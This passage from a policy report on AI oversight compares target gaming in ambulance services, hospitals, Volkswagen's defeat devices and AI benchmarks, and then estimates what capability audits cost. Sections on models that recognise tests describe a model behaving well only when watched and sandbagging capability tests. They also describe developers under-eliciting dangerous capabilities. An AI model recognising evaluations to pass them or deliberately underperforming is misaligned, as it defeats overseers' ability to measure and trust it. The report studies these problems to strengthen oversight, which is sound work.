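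The 2024 rise is the clearer evidence that companies respond to being scored. The researchers kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of the response to the ranking was therefore useful to people outside the companies.

The 2025 fall is harder to interpret because the researchers had rewritten the indicators, scored a different set of companies, and gathered the information themselves for six companies. Part of the drop comes from xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. Without them, the average would have been about 45.5, still well below 58. Some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

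Companies may have prepared answers to a familiar list of questions and scored lower when the list changed, which would be an example of Goodhart's law. But scores would also have dropped if the new questions were harder or if companies had become more secretive, and the averages don't show which of these caused the drop.

Five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. Developers in general published many test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, reflects how much the company disclosed rather than how safe its models are.

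### Where planning duties have reduced harm

In other industries, harm has fallen measurably after firms were required to plan and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that this might work because firms usually know more than regulators about their own risks and the cheapest ways to control them. Managers and employees may also be more willing to follow rules that their own organisation wrote. The approach suits industries in which firms differ widely and regulators find it hard to measure the results they want.

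During the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturing plants to examine their use of toxic chemicals and write plans for reducing pollution. Plants could generally choose whether to carry out their plans. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without this requirement. Plants that had to write plans reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent more than comparable plants did, and they were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. The effect faded after about six years.

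Comparing states over time helps rule out national trends as the explanation, though states that adopted planning rules may have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture. Plants also estimated their own releases and had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount, so some of the decline could have come from plants whose use fell below that amount.

If most of the effect is real, it probably arose because planning and pollution control supported each other. Wasted chemicals cost money to buy and to dispose of, so a manager who had to look for waste would often find savings worth making. This could also explain why the effect faded, since plants would have made the easiest savings first. Federal law also required many plants to publish their toxic releases each year, which gave regulators and neighbours a figure to compare with the plans.

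Food-safety plans follow a more detailed procedure called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The firm lists what could go wrong at each stage of production, then identifies the points where it can control each hazard. For a juice maker, one point might be the heating step. The firm sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature, and decides how often to check it. If a reading falls outside the limit, the firm must find and remove the cause, prevent a recurrence and keep the affected product off the market. It records all of this for inspectors.

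The US Food and Drug Administration published a HACCP rule for juice in 2001. *The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) used outbreak records to estimate the rule's effect and associated it with roughly 500 fewer juice-related illnesses a year. This estimate is uncertain because outbreaks are uncommon and a single large one can affect the average.

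The juice rule required producers to have a plan and to treat their juice in a way that reduced the most resistant relevant germ at least 100,000-fold. A well-written plan did not excuse a weaker treatment. The rules for meat and poultry also tie the plan to results. Coglianese and Lazer explain that inspectors may read the firm's records, take their own samples and make their own measurements. A firm can be in violation for shipping contaminated food, whatever is in its plan.

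Planning also addressed a weakness in direct observation. Meat inspectors had traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that rarely detects microbes. Controls throughout production could catch hazards that an inspector watching the line would miss. AI exercises that cover too little can miss hazards in the same way.

New York's hiring law lacked most of what made the food rules demanding. An employer whose tool produced an impact ratio of 0.5 had to publish the figure, but the law did not require it to find the cause or stop using the tool. The law also gave the regulator no easy way to identify which employers it covered. Its poor results are therefore stronger evidence against requiring documents without a duty to act or effective checking than against planning duties in general.

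Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks resemble HACCP plans in some respects, with capability thresholds in place of temperature limits. But they have no equivalent of the germ count or the annual release figures. A regulator cannot wait for enough catastrophes to see whether the frameworks work, and some of the dangers, as Cotra pointed out, have no settled measure yet. The evidence from pollution and food is therefore most relevant to AI harms frequent enough to count, such as wrongly rejected job applicants or successful frauds. For rarer dangers, capability exercises could supply some of the missing measurements, although developers may try to game those too.

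## How developers and models respond when test results are the target

A test score can rise because the system has improved, because the developer trained it on material close to the test, because the developer published only its best result, or because the system behaves differently when it is being tested. An overseer who sees only the score cannot tell which of these happened. When the test measures danger, the developer may want a low score.

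### Real gains and a spike at eight minutes

English ambulance services were given a single target, to reach 75 per cent of possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and responded with both real improvement and false records. From 2002 the government published a star rating for each service, and the chief executive of a service with no stars risked losing their job. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that 3 of 32 services met the target in 2000–2001 and 26 of 31 did in 2004–2005. Wales and Scotland adopted the same target without a published ranking, and their services continued to reach fewer than 60 per cent of these calls in time.

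Some of the recorded times in England were false. The number of responses should fall fairly smoothly as times get longer, but the health inspectorate found that some services had a spike at eight minutes and a sudden drop after it. The inspectorate used the counts between seven and eight minutes to predict the number between eight and nine, compared the prediction with the records, and concluded that about a third of services had altered times by hand. The largest alterations could have improved a service's result by at most 6 per cent, whereas results had improved by up to 20 per cent, so much of the gain was real.

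The gain in patients' health is less certain. The share of emergency calls classed as possibly life-threatening varied fivefold between ambulance services, and some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls within the eight-minute target. Response times hardly improved for less urgent calls, which that target did not cover.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a threshold effect in which a target pushes poor performers to improve but gives good ones a reason to slip back, so that results crowd around the target. In hospital emergency departments with a four-hour target, the distribution of waiting times peaked at four hours. Some hospitals brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while waiting times were being measured. In official figures for 2004–2005, 96 per cent of patients were within the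 target, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey reported waiting less than four hours. At one hospital, managers met a target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

An overseer could look for the same crowding just below thresholds in AI, but would need many results. A single estimate just under a threshold, such as Anthropic's figure of just below two for the speed-up of its research, is not evidence of gaming. If most developers' results landed just below their thresholds year after year, an overseer would have good reason to investigate.

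### Training towards the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, and developers widely used it to show their models' progress. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, which led the company to check whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

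OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, mostly tests that rejected correct fixes. One test required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. These 82 or so faulty tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would have struggled to score much above 84 per cent. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier estimate of the error rate, 5 to 10 per cent, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

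The models also had information about the tasks beyond what the test gave them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a setting that the tests required but the description left out. That information apparently came from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Google's model could do so from a task's ID number alone.

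Those 31 tasks are 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. The gain could have come from memory, but this is not proven, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks. The overlap also does not show that anyone cheated, since the tasks came from public code that many developers use for training, but accidental exposure inflates a score as much as deliberate exposure does.

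OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. According to Vaughan's *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (2026), the company withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, and named no replacement.

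The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro marked 249 of its 731 tasks as broken. In 9.4 per cent of all tasks, the main fault was a test so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. In roughly another quarter, a correct fix might fail. A model that failed all of that quarter could not have scored much above 75 per cent, but the best model scored 80.3 per cent. It must therefore have passed some of those tasks, perhaps by guessing what the hidden tests required or remembering it. However, OpenAI had found contamination to be rarer and milder in this benchmark than in the old one.

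*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much deliberately training a model for a test can improve its results. The study used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The researchers increased the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70 per cent while keeping the total amount of training fixed. The model's win rate on a set of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

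### Choosing which result to publish

Chatbot Arena estimates a model's strength based on which opponents it beats, so a score depends partly on which votes the model happened to receive. A developer that tests several versions privately and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as from the model's quality.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google was testing 10 in the first quarter of that year, and academic laboratories were testing none. To see how much luck mattered, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap was well within the margin of error, which was about 21 points either way. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained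 four places by chance.

The effect grows with the number of identical copies. A 21-point margin of error implies a standard error of about 11 points. On average, the best score from two copies is 0.56 standard errors, or about 6 points, above their true level. The excess is about 17 points for the best of 10 and about 22 for the best of 27.

Private testing is less misleading when the versions differ in quality. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and a developer that releases the stronger one gives its customers a better model. However, Arena did not guarantee that customers could use the version on its leaderboard. Developers can also collect users' questions through private versions and train on them. With three versions instead of one, the researchers' share of users' questions rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

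Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as they disclose in the paper. This is a reason for some caution about their criticism of rivals, but it hardly affects the experiment with identical copies. They want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. An overseer could similarly ask for a list of every test a developer ran and check it against the logs. However, developers might run fewer early tests if they had to disclose every result.

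### Volkswagen's test-recognising cars

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, which are harmful exhaust gases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised that they could not meet the limits and still attract enough buyers, so they decided to cheat on the test.

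Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published pattern of speeds. According to the regulators' notice of violation, reported in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern from signals that included the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during tests, so the cars met the limits, but it reduced the controls on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. The laboratory test was reliable, because repeating it would have given the same result, but it was not a valid measure of pollution on the road.

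Around 2012 some of the cars developed hardware faults, and engineers suspected that running in test mode put extra stress on the exhaust system. The indictment alleges that two managers encouraged further concealment after learning about the software. In 2014 Volkswagen changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test, and it also improved the detection. The company gave owners the change as an update and told regulators and customers that it would make the cars more durable and improve their emissions.

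By then, outsiders had tested the cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental research organisation, had hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars in everyday driving. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) used portable equipment on a range of Californian routes, and drove one car almost 4,000 kilometres. Two of the cars were also tested on rollers in the state regulator's laboratory, so the results could be compared with those from the road. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and another emitted 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The project award was about $69,000, according to a talk by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

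The road test showed a large discrepancy but not its cause. Regulators tested cars themselves and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. The Department of Justice says that for over 18 months, employees supplied data and presentations that attributed the discrepancy to innocent technical faults. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

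Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* notes that the agency added screening for such software a week after its first public notice. A settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the kind of equipment that had revealed the violations.

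Volkswagen was probably not the only carmaker to cheat on emissions tests. The research organisation ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesel cars built before Europe began on-road testing in 2017. It found suspicious emissions in 77 to 100 per cent of tests and vehicle averages. The ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, and a high reading suggests that a car has cheating software but does not prove it.

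### When a low score is the goal

A good programming score helps sell a model, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to find out why models were failing SWE-bench. The incentive reverses for dangerous capabilities. Developers benefit from weak elicitation because a high score may oblige them to add safeguards, delay a release or restrict who can use the model, while a low score lets them go ahead with the release.

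A developer can make a model look less capable without lying. It can leave a token limit at its default, keep a clumsy tool or count refusals as inability, and then accurately report that the model failed. For example, a developer that capped the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack at 10 million tokens could have truthfully reported no successes.

Faulty tasks also make a model look less capable than it is when their tests reject correct answers. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. At least six engineers examined each SWE-bench task that o3 had trouble with, but a developer has much less reason to pay for such a review when it benefits from the failures. An overseer should therefore ask how many failed attempts the developer reviewed and whether a person could have completed the tasks.

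Selective reporting can also make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model completes an attack in 30 per cent of attempts, and a developer runs five batches of three attempts. Each batch has about a 34 per cent chance of containing no successes, so the chance that at least one of the five contains none is 88 per cent. If the developer reports only that batch, the model looks harmless. The chance of at least one success across all 15 attempts is 99.5 per cent.

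Developers do have reasons to test thoroughly. Security teams pay for many of the abilities that attackers want, and people are likely to question a model that scores very well in programming and very poorly in hacking. Anthropic has also disclosed results that a company determined to look safe would have withheld. It published its model's near-perfect score on the Firefox test, and later announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

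However, Anthropic wrote its own framework and decides for itself when a threshold applies. Legal thresholds with expensive consequences would strengthen the incentive to score low. They would also apply to developers that are less willing to publish bad news. Outside testing does not remove the problem if the developer controls the testing. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

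### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests. But a language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often differ from ordinary requests and many descriptions of tests are public.

Evaluation awareness does the most damage to tests of behaviour, such as whether a model obeys a restriction when it could get round it. A model that obeys only when it recognises a test would pass and still be unsafe. A capability test can still be valid if the model recognises it, because the model may perform as well as it can anyway. But the model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, so a low score is poor evidence that it lacks the ability.

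A behavioural test provides weaker evidence when the model can recognise that it is being tested. If an evaluator runs 300 scenarios, all of them informative, and sees no misbehaviour, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves less than 1 per cent of the time in similar situations. But if the model recognised 80 per cent of the scenarios as tests, and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves in real use, only 60 scenarios are informative and the upper bound rises to about 5 per cent. If the model recognised 95 per cent, the bound is about 18 per cent. If it recognised them all, as the software in Volkswagen's cars did with laboratory tests, running more scenarios would not help.

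Evaluators do not know what share of tests the model recognised as tests. They can count the transcripts in which it writes that it may be in a test, but this count misses any recognition that the model does not put into words. It also includes cases in which the model mentions the possibility but behaves no differently. Rates are hard to compare between models because they depend on how realistic the scenarios were, so a lower rate could mean that the evaluators wrote more realistic tests. Comparing a model's behaviour in more and less realistic versions of the same scenario is more informative, because it measures whether awareness changes the behaviour.

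Evaluators can also state their conclusions less confidently. METR did so in its March review of Claude Opus 4.6, but took some reassurance from the weeks of public use without a major incident. Such use resembles the road test in the Volkswagen case, but is weaker evidence because nobody was systematically measuring the model's behaviour and some harmful behaviour might appear only in rare situations.

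To check for sandbagging, an evaluator can train the model further on similar tasks. If a little training raises the score sharply, the original score was too low, but the increase alone does not show whether the model was holding back or lacked practice. The distinction matters little for estimating what the model can do, but if the model was holding back, an overseer should trust its other test results less.

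Documents may be less help with a model than they were with Volkswagen, where prosecutors could reconstruct meetings at which people had discussed the cheating software. If a model underperforms because of something it learned in training, the developer may have no record of the cause and no employee who knows about it.

### Defences and what they cost

Private tasks reduce contamination. OpenAI now favours private tasks written specially by experts, with trained reviewers grading the answers, though it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. But secrecy makes faults harder to find. If nearly a third of the tasks in a public benchmark can be broken, a private one may be no better, and a developer that fails a secret test cannot easily contest the result. An overseer could have an independent expert check the tasks beforehand, and could publish them once they are no longer in use.

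Replacing tasks regularly limits the damage from leaks, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare, because the new tasks may be harder or easier. Evaluators can link the old and new scores by running older models on the new tasks, if developers still offer those models.

Unannounced tests make it harder for a developer to make special preparations, as hospitals did when they brought in extra staff. Bevan and Hood recommend random visits and some uncertainty about how inspectors will measure performance. To keep this fair, they would publish the procedure in advance and the details afterwards, much as drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Visits can also reveal problems that don't appear in reported figures. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where a staff member nearly always gave the inspectors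 a useful tip.

An AI evaluator could run tests through an ordinary customer account at random times to help confirm that customers get the same model the developer submitted for testing. But a customer's account includes the filters, so these tests measure the deployed system and may reveal little about the underlying model. A single test could also coincide with a brief fault, so testing on several random dates would be fairer to the developer.

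When outside evaluators elicit a model's capabilities, the developer no longer chooses the tools and budget, but the result depends on the evaluators' skill. When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified tools and token limits in February 2026, scores improved significantly. Epoch AI retested important models and now leaves the older results off its main graph. Equally capable models from two developers might likewise get different scores if different teams test them. Evaluators could report one result from a standard setup, to allow comparison, and another from their best attempt, to estimate the danger.

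The evaluator also has to want an accurate result. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. At the highest assurance level they describe, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say this is not yet feasible.

Comparing test results with behaviour in use exposed Volkswagen, but conditions that a laboratory can control vary on the road. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Dan Carder of West Virginia University's emissions centre said that the United States had no on-road standard for such vehicles, so "an absolute comparison between real-world and laboratory isn't possible". Volkswagen's discrepancy was large enough to be clear anyway, but if a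 car emitted 20 per cent more on a steep road, the extra load on its engine might explain the difference.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) made a similar comparison for programming. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the automated tests, and they would have rejected many of the fixes. Their judgement was closer to real use than the tests were, but the study covered only 19 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and other maintainers might have applied different standards.

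Evidence from use also arrives late. Volkswagen's cheating software first appeared in cars from model year 2009, and the road tests that exposed it were published in 2014. AI developers can get such evidence sooner by releasing a model to a small group and monitoring what the model does, although vetted users may never attempt what an attacker would.

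## What capability exercises cost

Private tasks, retesting and outside elicitation make an exercise harder to game but more expensive. The evaluator pays to build the tasks and time people doing them, and has to pay for both again when the tasks become too easy for newer models. The costs of computing, specialist staff, secure access and the developer's own staff time recur with each new model.

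Sperisen and colleagues spent less than $20 to have an AI agent solve their hacking challenges. That figure excludes the cost of building the challenges, which already existed from RAND's earlier trial with 157 people.

### Building tasks and timing people

METR compared models with skilled professionals in its time-horizon research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded.

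In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people, and more on bounties and infrastructure. If the $150,000 and the hours timed cover the same work, that is about $60 an hour. The author also wrote that good tasks are very expensive to create, so METR made as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. Halving the error bars takes about four times as many tasks, because they shrink roughly with the square root of the number of tasks.

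Timing experts gets more expensive as models improve, because the tasks have to be longer. The Decoder reports that METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for expert work in a later study. At that rate, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs $6,000. If half of all attempts fail and the failures take just as long, each usable time costs $12,000, and getting three for each of 20 tasks costs $720,000. Evaluators can save money by asking experts to estimate the times instead, as the UK AI Security Institute often does, but the estimates may be wrong.

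The new tasks may not stay useful for long either. METR expanded its set in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated.

### Computing

Short tasks are cheap to run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, run for a public leaderboard that compares AI agents. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800.

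Those attempts used an average of about 115,000 tokens each. The UK AI Security Institute allowed 100 million per attempt on its simulated company network, almost 900 times as many. At the leaderboard's average price of about $16 per million tokens, an attempt that used the full allowance would cost about $1,600. The actual cost depends heavily on the model. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Decoder reports that METR let its six AI models spend up to $10,000 on computing for another long task, speeding up the training of a small language model.

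An evaluator with little money therefore has a reason to set a low token limit even if it doesn't want to make the model look safe.

Mistakes also cost money. Kapoor and colleagues had paid for a large number of runs before they found that one of their agents had been given leaked test data, and they had to discard that agent's results. Changes to developers' interfaces also broke several of the team's tools, so even a finished test needs maintenance.

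### Staff, access and volunteers

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny. METR has not put a price on this work, but another organisation's budget allows a rough estimate. AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, wanted to raise $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune (2026). That comes to about $464,000 per staff-year, or $9,000 a week, including overheads. At that rate, METR's work would have cost about $250,000.

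METR obtained mostly documentary evidence. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Testing those models as well would have cost more. By contrast, METR did run a few tests of Mythos 5.1 before its release, but had to fit them into 10 business days of access.

The developer also has to provide equipment and staff time. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's staff had to sit for about fifteen interviews, supply data and decide what to redact. A documentary review can take more staff time than an exercise, because a model can attempt tasks without an engineer there to explain old decisions.

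Uplift studies need many more hours from people. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 22,600 hours, nine times as many as METR's professionals spent on its tasks. The researchers paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. At an assumed $25 an hour, the hourly pay would come to about $570,000. The trial also needed a biosafety laboratory, materials, laptops and phones, separate rooms for the two groups and an independent statistician.

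Even this trial was too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 75 people per group, which would have been enough if 18.8 per cent of people without AI and 40.4 per cent of those with it had finished the core tasks, as they expected, but far fewer did. With 300 people per group, the trial would have taken almost 90,000 hours and, at the same assumed rate, cost over $2 million in pay. A larger pilot might have revealed the problem sooner and led the researchers to choose easier tasks.

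On-screen studies are cheaper because they need no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* had 10 people without scientific backgrounds answer written questions over two months, and 47 people with programming experience do coding tasks. But neither on-screen nor laboratory studies can reuse their participants when a new model comes out, because those people are no longer novices at the tasks.

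### Prices for audits and for paperwork

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an outside audit lasting a few weeks to a few months could cost around $300,000 to $600,000. A more thorough one lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and continuous access with specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year. They call these loose estimates "with very high uncertainty". The estimates cover audits that combine system testing with document review and staff interviews, so they do not isolate the cost of a capability exercise.

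Official estimates for documentation are much lower. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that complying with the rules for high-risk uses would cost a supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500. Even the highest total, €14,500, is a small fraction of the cost of the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe.

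The comparison is unfair in several ways. The Commission estimated compliance costs for ordinary products, such as software that ranks job applicants, before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models. A frontier developer has far more to document. The Commission also included the supplier's own compliance work, such as ensuring data quality and human oversight, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimated the cost of an outsider's investigation. A fairer comparison would estimate the cost of both methods for the same model and the same question.

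### A budget for the cyber question

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a new model gives an unskilled attacker substantial help. Two people might spend six weeks on a documentary review, tracing the developer's claims, sampling logs and interviewing engineers. Evaluators running a capability exercise might spend eight person-weeks building each of three attack chains, then another 12 person-weeks running and scoring the tests. They would also pay experts for six 20-hour attempts at each chain and give the model ten attempts at each, with 100 million tokens per attempt.

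The staffing figures are assumptions. The prices are those above: $9,000 per person-week, $150 per expert hour and $1,600 per model attempt.

| Item | Documentary review | First exercise | Same exercise on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building or repairing tasks | None | $216,000 | $36,000 |
| Timing experts | None | $54,000 | None |
| Computing | Negligible | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Evaluators' time | $108,000 | $108,000 | $72,000 |
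| Developer's staff time | $36,000 | $36,000 | $18,000 |
| Total | $144,000 | $462,000 | $174,000 |

The first exercise costs about three times as much as the review, but repeating it on the next model costs only about a fifth more than another review. Over four models, the reviews would cost $576,000 and the exercises $984,000. If the evaluators had to build new tasks for the third model, the four exercises would cost about $1.27 million.

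The largest uncertainty is how long the attack chains take to build. If each took 16 person-weeks instead of eight, the first exercise would cost $678,000. The price of a review also depends on its depth. METR's work at Anthropic would have cost about $250,000 at the same rates, which is more than repeating this exercise would cost.

A trial with novices would add about $198,000 to the cost. Paying 150 people $30 an hour for 20 hours would account for $90,000, and the rest would cover the additional 12 person-weeks that running the trial might take. Nearly all of this would recur with each model. The overseer could save the money by testing the model alone first, since there is little need to recruit novices if the model completes the attacks from prompts that a novice could write.

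### Who pays

In the simplest arrangement, the developer hires the auditor, as anticipated in the White House Accord. An auditor with four equally large clients loses a quarter of its income if one leaves, and a developer that dislikes a report can look for a more lenient firm next time. The developer may also prefer the cheaper method or a low token limit, and can defend either as cost control.

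Brundage and colleagues want auditors to depend less on any one client as the level of assurance rises. At the higher levels, they would require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit. For example, developers could pay fees into a common fund, and a regulator could choose the auditor. American drug companies already pay fees that help fund the government's reviews of their products.

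METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, although it used free tokens, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But an evaluator can also depend on a company for access. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny. Midway through the work, before METR had reached a conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. An evaluator with a legal right to the data could have continued the check.

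Recruitment also ties evaluators to developers. One member of METR's team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who had no such conflict. Such conflicts are hard to avoid when developers and evaluators want to hire the same few specialists.

Donors can pay instead, but they have interests too. AVERI had raised $7.5 million when Fortune reported on it in January. Its donors include current and former employees of frontier developers and a company that insures AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped pay for the laboratory trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues say they consulted funders on aspects of the design but gave them no authority over it. They also registered their main analysis in advance, which limited anyone's ability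 to steer the result.

Public money avoids these ties. The British government gave the predecessor of the UK AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023. The money also had to cover research and building a team, so it is a poor guide to the price of a single exercise. It shows that a government can afford this work, but a future government could cut the funding, and the institute still needs developers to grant it early access.

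### The burden on small developers

A $1 million audit takes 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 20 per cent for one earning $5 million. Much of the cost is fixed, because attack chains take as long to build for a small company's model as for a large one's. Compulsory exercises could therefore help the largest developers by driving out smaller competitors.

New York and California partly avoid this by applying their main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's test for systemic risk depends mainly on computing power, so it could apply to a company with little revenue. A developer that can pay for that much computing can usually afford an audit, but a university or non-profit that received the computing as a grant might not be able to.

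A developer's revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are. A small company can adapt a powerful open model for hacking for a modest sum, and people can download the result for free. An overseer could test small developers' models without making the developers pay. It could also accept existing evidence about the original model and test only what the developer has changed.

Small buyers have the same problem. A local hospital cannot spend $462,000 to find out whether a $50,000 product works, but a group of 50 hospitals could share the cost at about $9,000 each.

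### Too few evaluators

More funding does not immediately provide qualified staff. METR says it sometimes measures a model late or skips it because its capacity is limited. A cyber exercise needs people who can attack networks, build realistic tasks and get a model to perform at its best, and AI developers offer such people well-paid jobs.

Other firms are entering the field. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Brundage told Fortune that existing accounting, auditing and testing firms could move into AI safety audits, or start-ups could do the work. Large firms can hire quickly, but they may find it easier to hire document reviewers than people who can break into a network. Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialists work as subcontractors, so that no single auditor needs every skill. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging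 Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

Shared test suites would reduce both the cost and the number of people needed. If five developers shared the attack chains in the budget above, each would pay $54,000 instead of $270,000 towards building and timing them, and each developer's first exercise would cost a total of $246,000. If the five released 20 models a year between them, building separate chains for every model would take about 720 person-weeks of evaluators' time, or roughly 15 full-time specialists. With one shared set and regular repairs, the same 20 exercises would take about 264 person-weeks, or five to six specialists. These figures cover only one kind of danger, and the saving would shrink if the tasks leaked or became too easy.

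Evaluators can share software more safely than tasks. Before the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. Kapoor and colleagues cut this to hours with a common interface. They also reduced the running time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. Evaluators could use the same software with private tasks.

Automation helps most with running tests and searching their logs. An automated search exposed the leaked data in Kapoor and colleagues' results. Automation helps much less with studies of beginners, who still have to spend hours at a laboratory bench or a keyboard. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower the cost of audits over time, but they warn that higher stakes may justify spending more on computing, which could cancel the savings.

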